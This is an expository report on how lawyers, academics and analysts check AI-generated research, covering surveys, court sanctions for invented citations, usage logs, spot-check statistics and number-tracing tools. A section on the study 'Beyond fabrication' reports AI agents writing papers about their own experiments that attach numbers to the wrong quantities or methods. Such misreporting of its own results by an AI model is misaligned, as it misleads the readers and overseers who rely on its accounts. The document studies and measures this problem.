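Most surveys of lawyers ask whether they use AI and how they feel about it, with few questions about checking. The closest is a survey of more than 250 legal professionals by Paragon Legal, a recruitment firm. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* reports that 67% had had to override or correct AI-generated legal output. These respondents must have looked at the output critically at least once, but they may have been correcting anything from an invented case to a contract clause they disliked. The figure doesn't show how often they checked or whether they opened a source. The other 33% could be people who check everything and have found no mistakes, or people who never check.

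In the same survey, 42% reported little or no trust in the technology, and 58% would not feel comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator. Low trust may lead a lawyer to check carefully, but it may just as well lead them to avoid AI for court work, or to use it uneasily under pressure.

The legal software company 8am ran a larger survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that 69% used general-purpose AI at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and that 39% said lack of trust in the results was a significant barrier to their firms adopting AI. LawNext's detailed account mentions no question about checking, but it does report that 54% of respondents said their firm gave no training in responsible AI use and had no plans to, and that 9% said their firm had a written policy that it actively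 enforced. Even an enforced policy would not prove that anyone reads the cases. The firm in *LNU v. Blanche*, for example, said that it prohibited AI and required its brief writers to check their citations.

Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,500 professionals in over two dozen countries, including lawyers, accountants and government staff. Among legal respondents who used AI, 80% used it for legal research, the most common use. The institute says its questions covered AI use and feelings about the business effects, which again leaves out what people do with the answers. LexisNexis surveys lawyers about their worries, and Dimitrov (2026) reports that 83% of lawyers in the latest survey feared inaccurate or fabricated information.

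Supio's *Why won't attorneys use AI output they can't verify?* reports that 99% of attorneys say they won't use AI content they cannot verify. This figure describes what attorneys require of a tool, and a lawyer can insist on links to every source without opening them. Supio also sells AI to law firms, and the result supports a sales argument for products with traceable sources.

Interviews have produced better descriptions of checking, though from very few people. For *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers who handle deals, contracts and compliance rather than court cases. One described finding the official text of each regulation the AI cited and comparing it with the AI's reading. Others said that false information was convincing because it was well organised and seemed to have sources, and that the lawyer became liable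 for it once it entered a draft. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, and 14 of the 18 had three years' experience or less. Such junior lawyers may do most of the checking in a firm, but we can't assume that the partners who sign the work check it the same way.

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) includes an even smaller exercise, in which four lawyers explained how they review another lawyer's work. One said they click through and read the citations. Another compares each sentence with the contract it describes, and a third checks that all the expected elements are present. These are the lawyers' own accounts of their habits, and nobody has recorded lawyers' clicks as *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* did for chatbot users.

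*No comprehensive picture of how lawyers, paralegals use AI* (Burns, July 2026) reports a legal expert's view that nobody has a full account of how lawyers use AI tools, let alone how they check them.

### How checks fail

Court records describe what lawyers did, or at least what they admitted when a judge demanded an explanation. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects these explanations from a review of dozens of American cases. Most often, the lawyers blamed an assistant. A Florida lawyer who was working without pay and had little experience of appeals hired a paralegal to draft a brief, then read, finalised and filed it without reviewing the authorities. An Arizona lawyer relied on the brief writer's experience and credentials.

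In *LNU v. Blanche*, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments. The two lawyers said they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing drafts, which the court called an extraordinary confession. They had assumed that the writers checked their own work, much as the marketing writer in Lee and colleagues' survey assumed that another team would verify the output. A lawyer can read a draft closely without opening any of the cases it cites, and good prose and a sensible argument don't show whether anybody read the sources.

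Deadlines caused other failures. An Indiana lawyer had three days for a brief and said he had no time to review his paralegal's draft carefully. Lawyers in Michigan said they normally checked filings strictly, but lost their internet connection shortly before a midnight deadline while assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits. They missed false text that AI had put in the descriptions of several cases. If their account is true, even people with a checking routine can fail to follow it under deadline pressure.

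Some lawyers believed their tool had made checking unnecessary. One in Washington, DC had used Lexis's Protégé AI since the previous summer and "never had a problem", so he ignored its warning to double-check citations. He had probably not checked enough of its answers to know whether they were sound. A Louisiana lawyer blamed false authorities on a check with Westlaw Precision, which she described as an AI-assisted tool, instead of Westlaw's standalone database. She could not give the court the research history because the lawyer who had produced the citations was suspended, so her account is difficult to test. A lawyer made the same basic mistake earlier, in *Mata v. Avianca*, by asking ChatGPT whether its own cases were real.

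The best-documented case of this kind is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). A court-appointed defence lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, by then part of Westlaw, and generate two appeal briefs. The law firm FBT Gibbons notes that the lawyer had never used CoCounsel before. He spent several hours adding to the drafts but did not adequately verify what was already there. The judges found three problematic citations. They first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", according to an extract on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

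The lawyer in *Farris* spent his time adding material. Studies that measure only how long people spend with an AI draft would not distinguish this from checking the authorities it cites.

One of 404 Media's examples involves a research agent. A lawyer in an antitrust dispute with Apple had ChatGPT's deep research mode write a petition for the resignation of Apple's chief executive, made several minor corrections and approved it for distribution. He said no human had spent more than about fifteen minutes on it. He called it a legal experiment, so the case is weak evidence of how lawyers treat agents' reports in ordinary work.

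These explanations are somewhat suspect. Lawyers facing punishment want to appear careless rather than dishonest, and a judge can't easily check a claim that illness, malware or an assistant was to blame. The *LNU* lawyers first blamed typing errors and denied using AI, and the judges concluded that they had knowingly or recklessly made false statements. The admissions are more credible than the excuses, because a lawyer gains nothing by falsely confessing to having read none of the cases.

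A few of the remedies would let the person who signs see whether the authorities were checked. A Texas lawyer now requires staff to attach a printout of each case with the relevant passage highlighted. The supervisor can then check in a minute or two whether the case supports the point it is cited for, although the case might still have been overruled. The *LNU* firm hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief its writers prepare.

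### Why the cases do not give a rate

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, maintains the main public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes some cases where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. An entry can involve just a warning, and only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction.

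Unlike lawyers, many people who represent themselves have neither a subscription to a legal database nor the training to read a case. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit users who sought legal advice from AI. A minority verified the advice by comparing several AI models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Others acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. These cases are not evidence of how professionals check.

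The number of cases involving lawyers could grow several times over even if lawyers checked as carefully as before, and it could grow even if they checked more carefully. It depends on how many filings contain AI research, what share of those contain an error that the lawyer missed, how often somebody notices, and how often a judge then writes about it. The 8am survey suggests that the number of filings containing AI research has risen steeply, and judges now know what to look for.

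The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of lawyer. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases up to October 2025 that involved lawyers or paralegals. Of the 129 firms and offices responsible, 50% were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices may well have less time and fewer people to check citations, as Pfefferkorn suggests, but she also describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for a large share of the cases even if every firm were equally careful. The cases also do not show that general chatbots are riskier than legal tools. Half of the 34 cases that named a tool involved ChatGPT, but the other 80 cases did not name one, and nobody knows how many lawyers used ChatGPT without trouble.

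Some errors also never reach the database. Misdescribed real cases are the most likely to go unnoticed, as the Ninth Circuit also observed, but opponents can miss invented cases too. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's lawyers answered the opening brief without mentioning its two nonexistent cases, and one of the disciplined lawyers found them while preparing for the hearing. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the lawyers on both sides had filed invented citations.

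## Whether academics open and read the cited sources

Much like lawyers, academics answer for the sources cited in the papers they sign. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 94 people in computer science research who was mainly responsible for verifying references, and 86 said the authors. Opposing lawyers can search a court filing for false citations, but the main outside check on a scientific paper is peer review, in which a few other researchers read the manuscript and advise whether to publish it.

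Long before AI could suggest papers, academics cited some they had not read. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an older estimate that 80% of authors did not read the full text of the papers they cited. It also describes a letter from 1980, which takes a minute or two to read and reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Later papers have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often to argue that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. All of these citations would pass a check that the cited source exists.

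### What researchers say

Xu and colleagues posted a link to their survey on social media and emailed it to 300 researchers chosen at random from the programme committees and author lists of leading conferences. They received 97 responses and excluded three with contradictory answers. The response rate is unknown because anyone could follow the public link. People who worry about fake citations were probably more likely to answer. The respondents worked mostly on AI and computer security, so the survey is weak evidence about fields such as history or chemistry. Thirteen were undergraduates, and 14 had never published a peer-reviewed paper.

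According to the paper, 39 of 94 respondents (41.5%) said they had copied a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking its content, 13 of them often and 26 rarely. BibTeX is a file format for details such as a paper's title, authors and year. Someone who copies an entry unchecked may still have read the cited paper closely.

Fewer respondents, 13 of the 75 who used AI tools for research (17%), admitted to citing an AI-suggested paper without reading its full text. Eight had done so once or twice and five often. Some of the 13 may have read the abstract, which can be enough for a simple claim. But 25 of the 75 said they did not use chatbots to find references. If none of those 25 had cited an AI-suggested paper, the rate among the other 50 was 26%.

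Answers were different when the question didn't mention AI. Xu and colleagues asked whether respondents would cite a paper from its abstract or title without access to the full text. Of 84 respondents, 35 said they would if necessary and three said they often did, a total of 45%. People may find it easier to admit to skipping a paywalled paper than one that a chatbot recommended, in which case the 17% is too low.

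Most respondents (65 of 75, or 87%) said that when an AI tool gives them a reference that looks perfect, they always verify it in an outside source such as Google Scholar. Fewer (48 of 84, or 57%) said they always check that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it. Another 20 said they do so most of the time, 14 only for critical claims and two rarely.

Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated how carefully they check references, because 87% said they verify them but 41.5% said they had copied them unchecked. Respondents probably did exaggerate, but both answers could be true. A researcher can look up every suggested paper on Google Scholar and then paste in the reference from its "Cite" button without checking it. That button was the main source of reference details for 61 of 84 respondents.

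Thirty respondents answered the questions for peer reviewers. Seven said they check the reference list carefully, 18 skim it and five do not check it. The paper combines the last two groups when it reports that 76.7% do not check thoroughly. Even a random sample of 30 people would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 59% to 88%. Twenty-eight reviewers looked for important missing work, and only ten looked for papers that did not exist. Half had rarely or never clicked a link in a submission to confirm that a paper was real.

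### Trust after fifteen minutes

Some researchers are ready to trust an AI tool before they have had much chance to check it. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested CoSLR, the team's AI system for systematic reviews, which are literature reviews with a documented search and explicit rules for including studies. Users must approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include and validate the final report. The 63 participants, mostly software engineering students and researchers, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes, then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

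The 22 participants (34.9%) mentioned earlier rated their trust 4 or 5 out of 5, another 22 chose the middle of the scale, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues describe the first group as willing to accept unchecked output, but people who report high trust may still check it. Of the 40 participants who identified as researchers, 30% gave a high rating, compared with 43.5% of the other 23. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

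A user can pass each approval step with a single confirmation, so someone who already trusts the output can comply without opening a source. Islam and colleagues suggest making users open a cited source at the stages where an error would do the most harm. Several participants wanted checking to be easier and asked for clearer links between the system's statements and the papers behind them.

### Traces in published papers

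Published papers contain some evidence of what authors did, apart from what they say in surveys. Xu and colleagues took 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used software to compare the cited titles with academic databases and the web. The software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people checked by hand over about a month. They found that 604 papers (1.07%) had at least one reference that was untraceable or had a wrong title. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

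These rates are low compared with how often models invent references. Xu and colleagues also asked 13 models for lists of references, and the share that were invalid ranged from 14% to 95% depending on the model. If many authors had pasted such lists into their papers unchecked, far more than 1.61% of papers would contain a false reference. Most authors therefore either find their references elsewhere or confirm that they exist, which fits the 87% who say they do.

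Sixteen papers cite "AugMix", a method for making image classifiers more robust, under the same wrong title, probably copied from the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. Those 16 groups of authors did not compare the title with the first page of the paper, though some of them may have read it. The software can't detect when a reference is correct but none of the citing authors opened the paper.

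### Researchers under observation

Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) observed 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, in think-aloud video sessions of 60 to 90 minutes for *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*. Each participant used an AI tool of their choice, then Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which searches and summarises the literature. Of the named tools, Elicit is the most like a research agent. The participants started from papers near their own fields, so they knew more about the subject than many people who use research agents.

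Eleven of the 15 academics never came to trust the tools permanently and had to re-establish their trust by checking. Eight checked names, years and citations by hand, often more than once. One read the abstract first to make sure the tool was not inventing things or taking them out of context, because that had happened before. Another asked a chatbot for the references behind its claims, which is a weak check on its own because the chatbot can invent references too.

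All 15 participants also relied on signs of credibility. They trusted a paper more if they knew its authors, and otherwise looked at its methods, citation count or place of publication. These signs are a reasonable way to judge a real paper that a search tool has found, but a poor way to tell whether a paper exists. Xu and colleagues explain that language models build false references out of real authors' names and real journals. Recognising an author's name also doesn't show that the paper contains the claim. One participant had received a citation that was surely real but had "no connection" to the research.

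Gautam and colleagues' figures of 11 and eight count the people whose words or actions fitted a theme, not the checks they made, so a person who checked one citation counts the same as a person who checked 30. Most of the checks they describe concern reference details and abstracts. Few of the participants they quote mention the full text, though one had compared AI answers with papers and found that the answers missed the important information. The participants probably checked at least as much as they normally do, because a researcher was watching.

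### How peer reviewers choose

A peer reviewer, like the reader of a research agent's report, reads a text full of citations that someone else chose. Fang and colleagues recruited 12 reviewers through their own contacts, six from AI and six from human-computer interaction. They interviewed them about citations in submitted manuscripts, whether a person or an AI tool had found the sources.

The reviewers checked references selectively and thought it more important to judge whether a paper was new. They opened the sources behind its main claims, such as the gap it was meant to fill or the rival methods it was meant to beat, and mostly skipped the background. One thought that only three to five of the hundred citations in a manuscript might matter. This roughly fits the rule p × d × L > c, since an error in a central claim does more damage. But reviewers also followed their interests, and one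 said the main reason to open a reference was to learn something.

Reviewers' knowledge of a field limited what they could check. One thought that a person who does not know the field well cannot verify 90% of the citations. Another avoided strong criticism in unfamiliar areas, so an error can remain even when a reviewer suspects it.

Reviewers generally assumed that citations were sound until they came across a mistake, and one saw checking the literature as the author's job. This assumption is safer when authors have found and read the papers themselves. If an author copies a passage from a research agent's report without opening its sources, and the reviewers assume the author read them, the paper can be published without anyone having checked the passage against its sources.

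Fang and colleagues then surveyed 203 reviewers who had published at one of two large conferences. Lack of time was a problem for 88% of them, and 63% had trouble finding the exact passage that was supposed to support a claim. This agrees with Rasheed and colleagues' argument that finding the passage is the main effort in checking whether a source supports a claim. Some of the cited papers were inaccessible to 40% of the reviewers, who may then have been able to read only the abstracts. Only about 3% to 4% of those invited completed the survey, and they may care more about citations than most.

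### What the Asta logs count

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from Asta, a public research assistant from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The logs cover 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and similar actions between February and August 2025, from users who had agreed to share them. Asta had two tools. PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers with a short note on the relevance of each. ScholarQA takes about two minutes to write a report in several sections with citations. It resembles a research agent but does much less searching.

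Haddad and colleagues define the click-through rate as the share of reports, including PaperFinder lists, on which the user clicked at least one link to a paper's page on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The rate was at least 15% for PaperFinder and roughly 5% for ScholarQA. Within ScholarQA, it was 5.5% for reports that an AI judge rated as good and about 4% for the rest.

A user who opens one of 40 cited papers therefore raises the rate as much as one who opens all 40. The link also leads to a page about the paper, where the user typically finds the abstract and has to click again for the full text. So users probably followed a link and went on to read at least one paper in full for well under 5% of ScholarQA reports.

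Users who click on a source may not be checking the report. They may only want to save the reference or read the paper for its own sake. PaperFinder's click rate is higher partly because people who search for papers want to open them.

Users can also check a citation without clicking a link to the paper. Clicking a citation in ScholarQA first opens a card that shows excerpts from the paper next to the claim, and Haddad and colleagues count these clicks separately. A user who reads the excerpt has partly checked whether the paper supports the claim, but the system chose the excerpt and may have left out a qualification elsewhere in the paper. Other users check outside Asta, and its logs don't record this. Some already know the literature. One user complained that a report was "leaving out some key details from Magalhaes et al 2013", which a reader who knows the paper could notice from memory.

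Users opened these cards 27% more often (a relative increase) on their fourth query than on their first. Over the same span, clicks on paper links in PaperFinder fell by 24%. Haddad and colleagues say this is because the list itself tells users enough.

Half of all ScholarQA sessions lasted eight minutes or less, including the wait for the report, so any careful reading of the cited papers must mostly have happened elsewhere or later. About half of the users returned to an earlier report, typically after a few hours, but the logs do not record what they read in between.

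Members of the public click on an AI summary's sources even less often. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). People clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the short AI-written summary that Google places above some search results. This count includes only the first three cited sources, and only when the source was the next page the person visited. People clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

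Asta's click rate is about five times Google's, but that doesn't show its users are more diligent, because the two rates measure different things. A ScholarQA report has many more links than a Google summary, and a click in a report counts even if the user looked at other things first. Suppose a report cites 20 papers, and users who click at all open one or two of them. Across all users, that is 0.25% to 0.5% of the cited papers, while Google's 1% spread over three links is about 0.33% per link. A cited paper in Asta may be no more likely to get a click than a source in a Google summary. People also search Google for trivial things that aren't worth checking.

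### How far the accounts agree

In Xu and colleagues' survey, 57% of researchers say they check every time that a source contains the claim they cite it for. In Asta's logs, users click through to a source on about 5% of written reports. Much of this gap arises because the 57% is a share of people and concerns claims in their own papers, while the 5% is a share of all reports, including those nobody used.

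A researcher might ask for 20 reports while exploring a subject, take claims from only one of them and read the source of each claim. That researcher could truthfully say they check sources "every single time" and still click through on only 5% of reports. About half of the queries to ScholarQA were broad explorations of a topic, and checking a report that will never be used in any work would waste time.

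This explanation would be more convincing if people who were clearly writing something clicked much more often. When users gave a long account of their research or pasted in paragraphs from a draft, the odds of a click were 1.47 times as high as for other queries. But the odds were only 0.62 times as high when users specified a citation format, as in one request for a 17,000-word theoretical framework with page numbers in the citations. If the usual click rate is 5%, these ratios correspond to rates of about 7% and 3%.

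Haddad and colleagues attribute the low rate for such requests to users' disappointment that ScholarQA cannot change its citation style. Another possible reason is that some of these users wanted finished text and did not plan to read the sources. Another user asked for a doctoral proposal that would "devour Turnitin detection bots", meaning the software universities use to detect copied or AI-written work. The logs do not separate students from professors, so students with assignments to hand in may account for much of the low rates.

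Even 7% is low for people who bring their own drafts. Evidence cards and searches outside Asta could account for some of the missing checks, but probably not for the whole gap between the logs and the survey. Most plausibly, academics usually confirm that a suggested paper exists, read the sources behind a few central claims and take much of the rest on trust. When surveyed about all the claims, they probably describe the care they take with the central ones. The 12 reviewers openly described working this way. They saw checking as the authors' job, so they had less reason to present themselves as careful.

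## Spot-checking figures and rerunning queries

Some academics spot-check a report by reading the sources behind a few central claims and judging the rest by what they find. Analysts and consultants can do the same with reports made up largely of figures. They can also ask the agent the same question again and treat a matching answer as a reason to trust the first.

Both shortcuts suit figures, because two numbers either match or differ. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four research agents write reports on the shares of large American companies. The reports averaged 19 to 27 claims, depending on the agent, and about four-fifths were numerical. The cited sources supported 53% to 86% of the claims, and for every agent they supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones. AI models judged the claims, and the agents date from 2025, so today's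 rates probably differ.

### What analysts say they do

There is little direct evidence on how analysts check AI output, and most of it concerns chatbots. The closest evidence comes from *Vibe Analysis*, for which Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in eight countries who make charts and other visualisations from data, for about half an hour each. Eight said they looked for visible errors, which one called "the sniff test". Five made spot checks, and five compared summary statistics, such as the minimum and maximum, with the source data. Four ran the code the AI had written, three went back to the raw data and two consulted trusted outside sources. These counts show which methods people mentioned in a short interview, not how often they use them.

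One participant, whose rule was "never trust LLM [large language model] output", checked whether a few data points were valid. Another had seen AI-written code that ran without trouble but grouped the data incorrectly, with results that "look very fine at first glance". Comparing totals with the source data will catch some of these errors, which a quick look at the results will miss.

Analysts who interpret interviews and other texts also seem to judge mostly by appearance. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) reports that most trusted AI output if the results seemed meaningful and well made, and few examined the model's reasons. Those who knew the weaknesses of language models valued detailed reasons but preferred to look at the data directly.

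For financial analysts, the evidence is indirect. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added an AI assistant to its platform at no extra cost to subscribers. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) used 46,853 company analyses by American analysts to compare reports that cited FactSet with other reports, before and after the launch. After the launch, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more distinct sources, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those in other reports. The decline occurred mainly among analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. A statistical model given the same information did not get worse.

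Xue and colleagues conclude that AI made information easier to gather, while the attention needed to verify and digest it stayed scarce. Hurried checking would produce this pattern, but so would trouble weighing conflicting signals, which also became more common in the reports. Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet, but not who had used the assistant or what anyone had checked. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 55% of professional analysts had concerns about accuracy or bias in AI output. That figure doesn't show how many of them check the output, just as lawyers' fear of fabricated cases doesn't show how many lawyers check. The researchers in these studies did not observe financial analysts, auditors, journalists or intelligence analysts checking a report.

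### Tracing one figure

Suppose a market report says that a retailer's online sales grew 18% in 2025 and cites the company's annual report. A reader searches the annual report for "18%" and finds it twice, once as the growth in the number of online orders and once as the share of all sales made online. Online sales themselves grew 11%, so the claim is wrong even though the number appears in the cited source.

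To trace the figure, the reader checks the surrounding text to confirm that it measures the same thing, for the same company or division, over the same period, in the same unit. A report might present a median as an average, or one country's growth as worldwide growth. If the cited page took the number from somewhere else, the reader follows it back to the original table or dataset. Where the underlying amounts are available, the surest test is to recompute the figure, which here means dividing online sales in 2025 by online sales in 2024.

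A number can appear in an agent's result files without coming from the result that the paper describes. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked for this in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, using the agents' public result files to trace the numbers. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result that the paper described and 53 did not.

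Of those 53 numbers, 47 were in the files but had been misplaced, meaning that the papers used them for the wrong quantity or method, and only six were missing from the files. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but in the files 1.57 was the time in seconds a step took. Others gave a standard deviation as an average, or credited a new method with a competing method's score. After an adjustment for how the researchers had drawn the sample, misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

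A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files misses most of these errors. In this study, such a program accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also found a match for 88% of numbers that the researchers had deliberately altered, because an agent's files contain so many values. One reported result, 0.1000, matched 24 entries, and the entry with the best-fitting label was a configuration setting.

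Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also tests where a number comes from. It starts by finding every entry that rounds to the number in the paper. It then compares the words around the number with the words that label each entry, using the score

shared words ÷ √(all distinct words × words around the number)

If a sentence has nine relevant words and an entry's label has four words that all occur in the sentence, the score is 4 ÷ √(9 × 9), or about 0.44. The best entry must score at least 0.12. The checker then repeats the search with ten nearby decoy values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for 0.4583, and certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than every decoy.

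The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the human labels confirmed 78 of those (92%). The researchers had deliberately included many numbers that the checker approved, and they estimate that it would certify only 23% of the numbers in such papers. At those rates, it would certify about 18 of 80 figures, and one or two of the 18 would be wrong. Most of the figures it did not certify were also sound (57% in one sample and 72% in the other), so an uncertified figure needs checking by hand but is not necessarily wrong.

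The 81% may not hold for reports based on web pages, which are written for people and usually label their numbers more clearly than an experiment's log files do. But the weak test is used there too. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a financial research agent whose software accepts a draft only if every source it cites and every number it contains appears in the agent's notes. If two drafts fail, the software fills in a fixed template from the notes instead. This keeps out invented numbers, but it would accept last year's revenue presented as this year's. The agent also displays the cited text for each claim, so a reader can compare the two, which the software does not do.

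### How much a random sample shows

Tracing every figure in a long report takes too long, so many readers check a few. Take a report with 80 cited claims, four of them wrong, and a reader who checks ten at random. The chance that the first claim is sound is 76/80. If it is, the chance that the next one is sound is 75/79, and so on. The chance that all ten are sound is

(76/80) × (75/79) × … × (67/71) ≈ 0.58

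This reader finds no error 58% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader would need to check 42 claims, more than half of those in the report. Both figures depend heavily on how many claims are wrong.

| Wrong claims among 80 | Chance that 10 random checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 62 |
| 4 | 58% | 42 |
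| 8 | 33% | 24 |
| 16 | 9% | 13 |

These figures are correct only if a check always reveals an error. If a check reveals it only nine times in ten, the 58% rises to 62%.

Checking a small random sample of claims will usually expose a bad report, but it can easily miss the errors in a better one. In the study by Haque and colleagues, about nine of the 19 claims in the report from the weakest agent, Grok, were unsupported, and five random checks would find at least one of them 98% of the time. The strongest agent, OpenAI's, left about three of 23 claims unsupported, and ten checks would miss all three 16% of the time. If ten random checks of an 80-claim report find no errors, the reader can be 95% confident only that at most 19 claims are wrong.

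Checking a sample is also a poor way to remove errors. In the example, the 42 checks would find two of the four wrong claims on average. The reader would have to check 79 of the 80 claims for a 95% chance of finding all four.

Finding an error in a spot check should change how the reader treats the unchecked claims. If a reader checks ten of a report's 80 claims and finds one wrong, the best single estimate is that about seven of the remaining 70 are wrong too. Correcting only that error and sending the report out ignores what the check implies about the other claims. It would be more sensible to check the rest or redo the research.

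### Choosing the claims

A random sample is as likely to include a company's founding date as the profit forecast behind a recommendation to buy its shares. Readers can instead check claims that matter or look doubtful. Both choices fit the rule p × d × L > c, since *L* is larger for an important claim and *p* is larger for a doubtful one.

Aiming checks at doubtful claims helps more when the reader's suspicions are accurate. Suppose 20 of the 80 claims look doubtful and three of the four errors are among them. Ten checks within those 20 will find at least one error 89% of the time, compared with 42% for ten random checks across the report. If all four errors are in claims that look fine, the aimed checks will find nothing, which is a real danger with research agents because their errors often look ordinary.

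Software can help reviewers choose which claims to check. In *EVIDENCELENS*, Gu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that splits an AI's answer about a company into separate claims and ranks them by how much they need review. A claim's score starts at half the gap between the model's confidence and the strength of the evidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The prototype adds 0.3 if some evidence contradicts the claim, 0.1 if all the evidence is of one kind (text, tables or charts), and 0.1 if the claim is an explanation with weak support. For example, a claim with confidence 0.9, evidence strength 0.5 and a contradicting footnote, with evidence from both text and tables, would score 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

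In one demonstration, an AI answer attributed a company's higher profit margin to greater efficiency and said one-off gains had played no major part. The prototype marked the second statement for review because a footnote about an asset sale and a jump in other income contradicted it. An analyst who checked only whether the margin had risen would have found nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues show just two such cases and have not tested whether analysts find more errors with the tool. If the software misses the contradicting footnote, it ranks the claim lower for review.

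Finding no errors in a report's important claims is weak evidence that the rest is correct. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed, an AI judge rated papers by Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly for integrity as papers by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the automatic checker certified 63% of the numbers in the GPT-5.6 Sol papers and only 14% in the Opus papers. The judge applied about 2.4 criteria per paper to tracing numbers, so it probably looked at a few headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesise that Opus reported those correctly and that many of its other numbers were harder to trace.

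The two approaches work best together. The reader checks every claim that the recommendation depends on, then a few of the others at random to judge the quality of the report as a whole.

### Checking an article against its data

Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, recorded how people do this when the data is at hand. They recruited 24 people through university mailing lists and research groups, and analysed 22 after losing data for the other two. Most knew data and AI tools well, but they were not professional fact-checkers. Each read an article about the film industry that contained six planted claims, of which three were true, two were misleading and one was impossible to settle from the data. A browser extension offered an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a table of 1,724 films and a tool for building charts. It logged what participants did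 for up to half an hour while they thought aloud.

Fifteen participants let the AI pick out claims and then added to its list. The other seven began by scanning the article themselves for numbers, superlatives and comparisons. On average, participants reached a verdict on six claims.

Nine participants usually started with an AI verdict and confirmed it by hand, six worked by hand and used AI as a supplement, and four ran both side by side. Participants used the chart builder on 67% of the claims they investigated, and 55 times they built a chart after the automatic check had finished. Many participants therefore did not simply accept the AI's verdict. However, a researcher was watching, and the right dataset was already loaded, whereas someone reading a research agent's report would often have to find the data first.

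The researchers could compare 79 verdicts on the planted claims with their own. Participants were right in 42 of 45 verdicts on true claims, but in only 15 of 29 on misleading ones. The automatic check was right in 12 of those 29. Most of the misjudgements concerned one claim based on a correct figure. Dramas did have the highest average rating in the data, but the article concluded that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. Tracing the figure would only have confirmed it, so participants had to notice that the ratings did not support such a broad conclusion.

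Ten participants stopped only when several tools agreed. One said that if both AI tools gave the same answer, "I'm mostly sure it is correct." But both tools ran on GPT-4.1 and used the same data, so they were likely to make some of the same mistakes.

### What a rerun can reveal

People who ask an AI again repeat the question to the same system, put it to a different model, or ask the system whether its answer was right. Studies rarely count these methods separately. In the interviews by Spivak and colleagues, three of the 18 participants had the same model or another one check or test the work. Two of the 22 people in the film study checked one AI tool against the other. *From keywords to semantics* (2025) describes people searching for datasets who put several versions of a query to several models and used the models only to validate what they had found with other tools.

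*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) gives a rough count for students, based on their comments about how they recognise invented answers. Verification came up in 46% of the comments, and 30% of those, or about 14% of all comments, described going back to the same model to ask again or to ask for more detail, a source or how confident it was. None of these studies measures how often professionals rerun a research agent.

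Rerunning a query can expose inconsistent answers. One student reasoned that if the answer changes each time, the model is probably guessing. Six of the 18 people Spivak and colleagues interviewed complained about such inconsistency. When two runs give different figures for the same quantity, at least one is wrong, so the reader knows to trace that quantity to its source.

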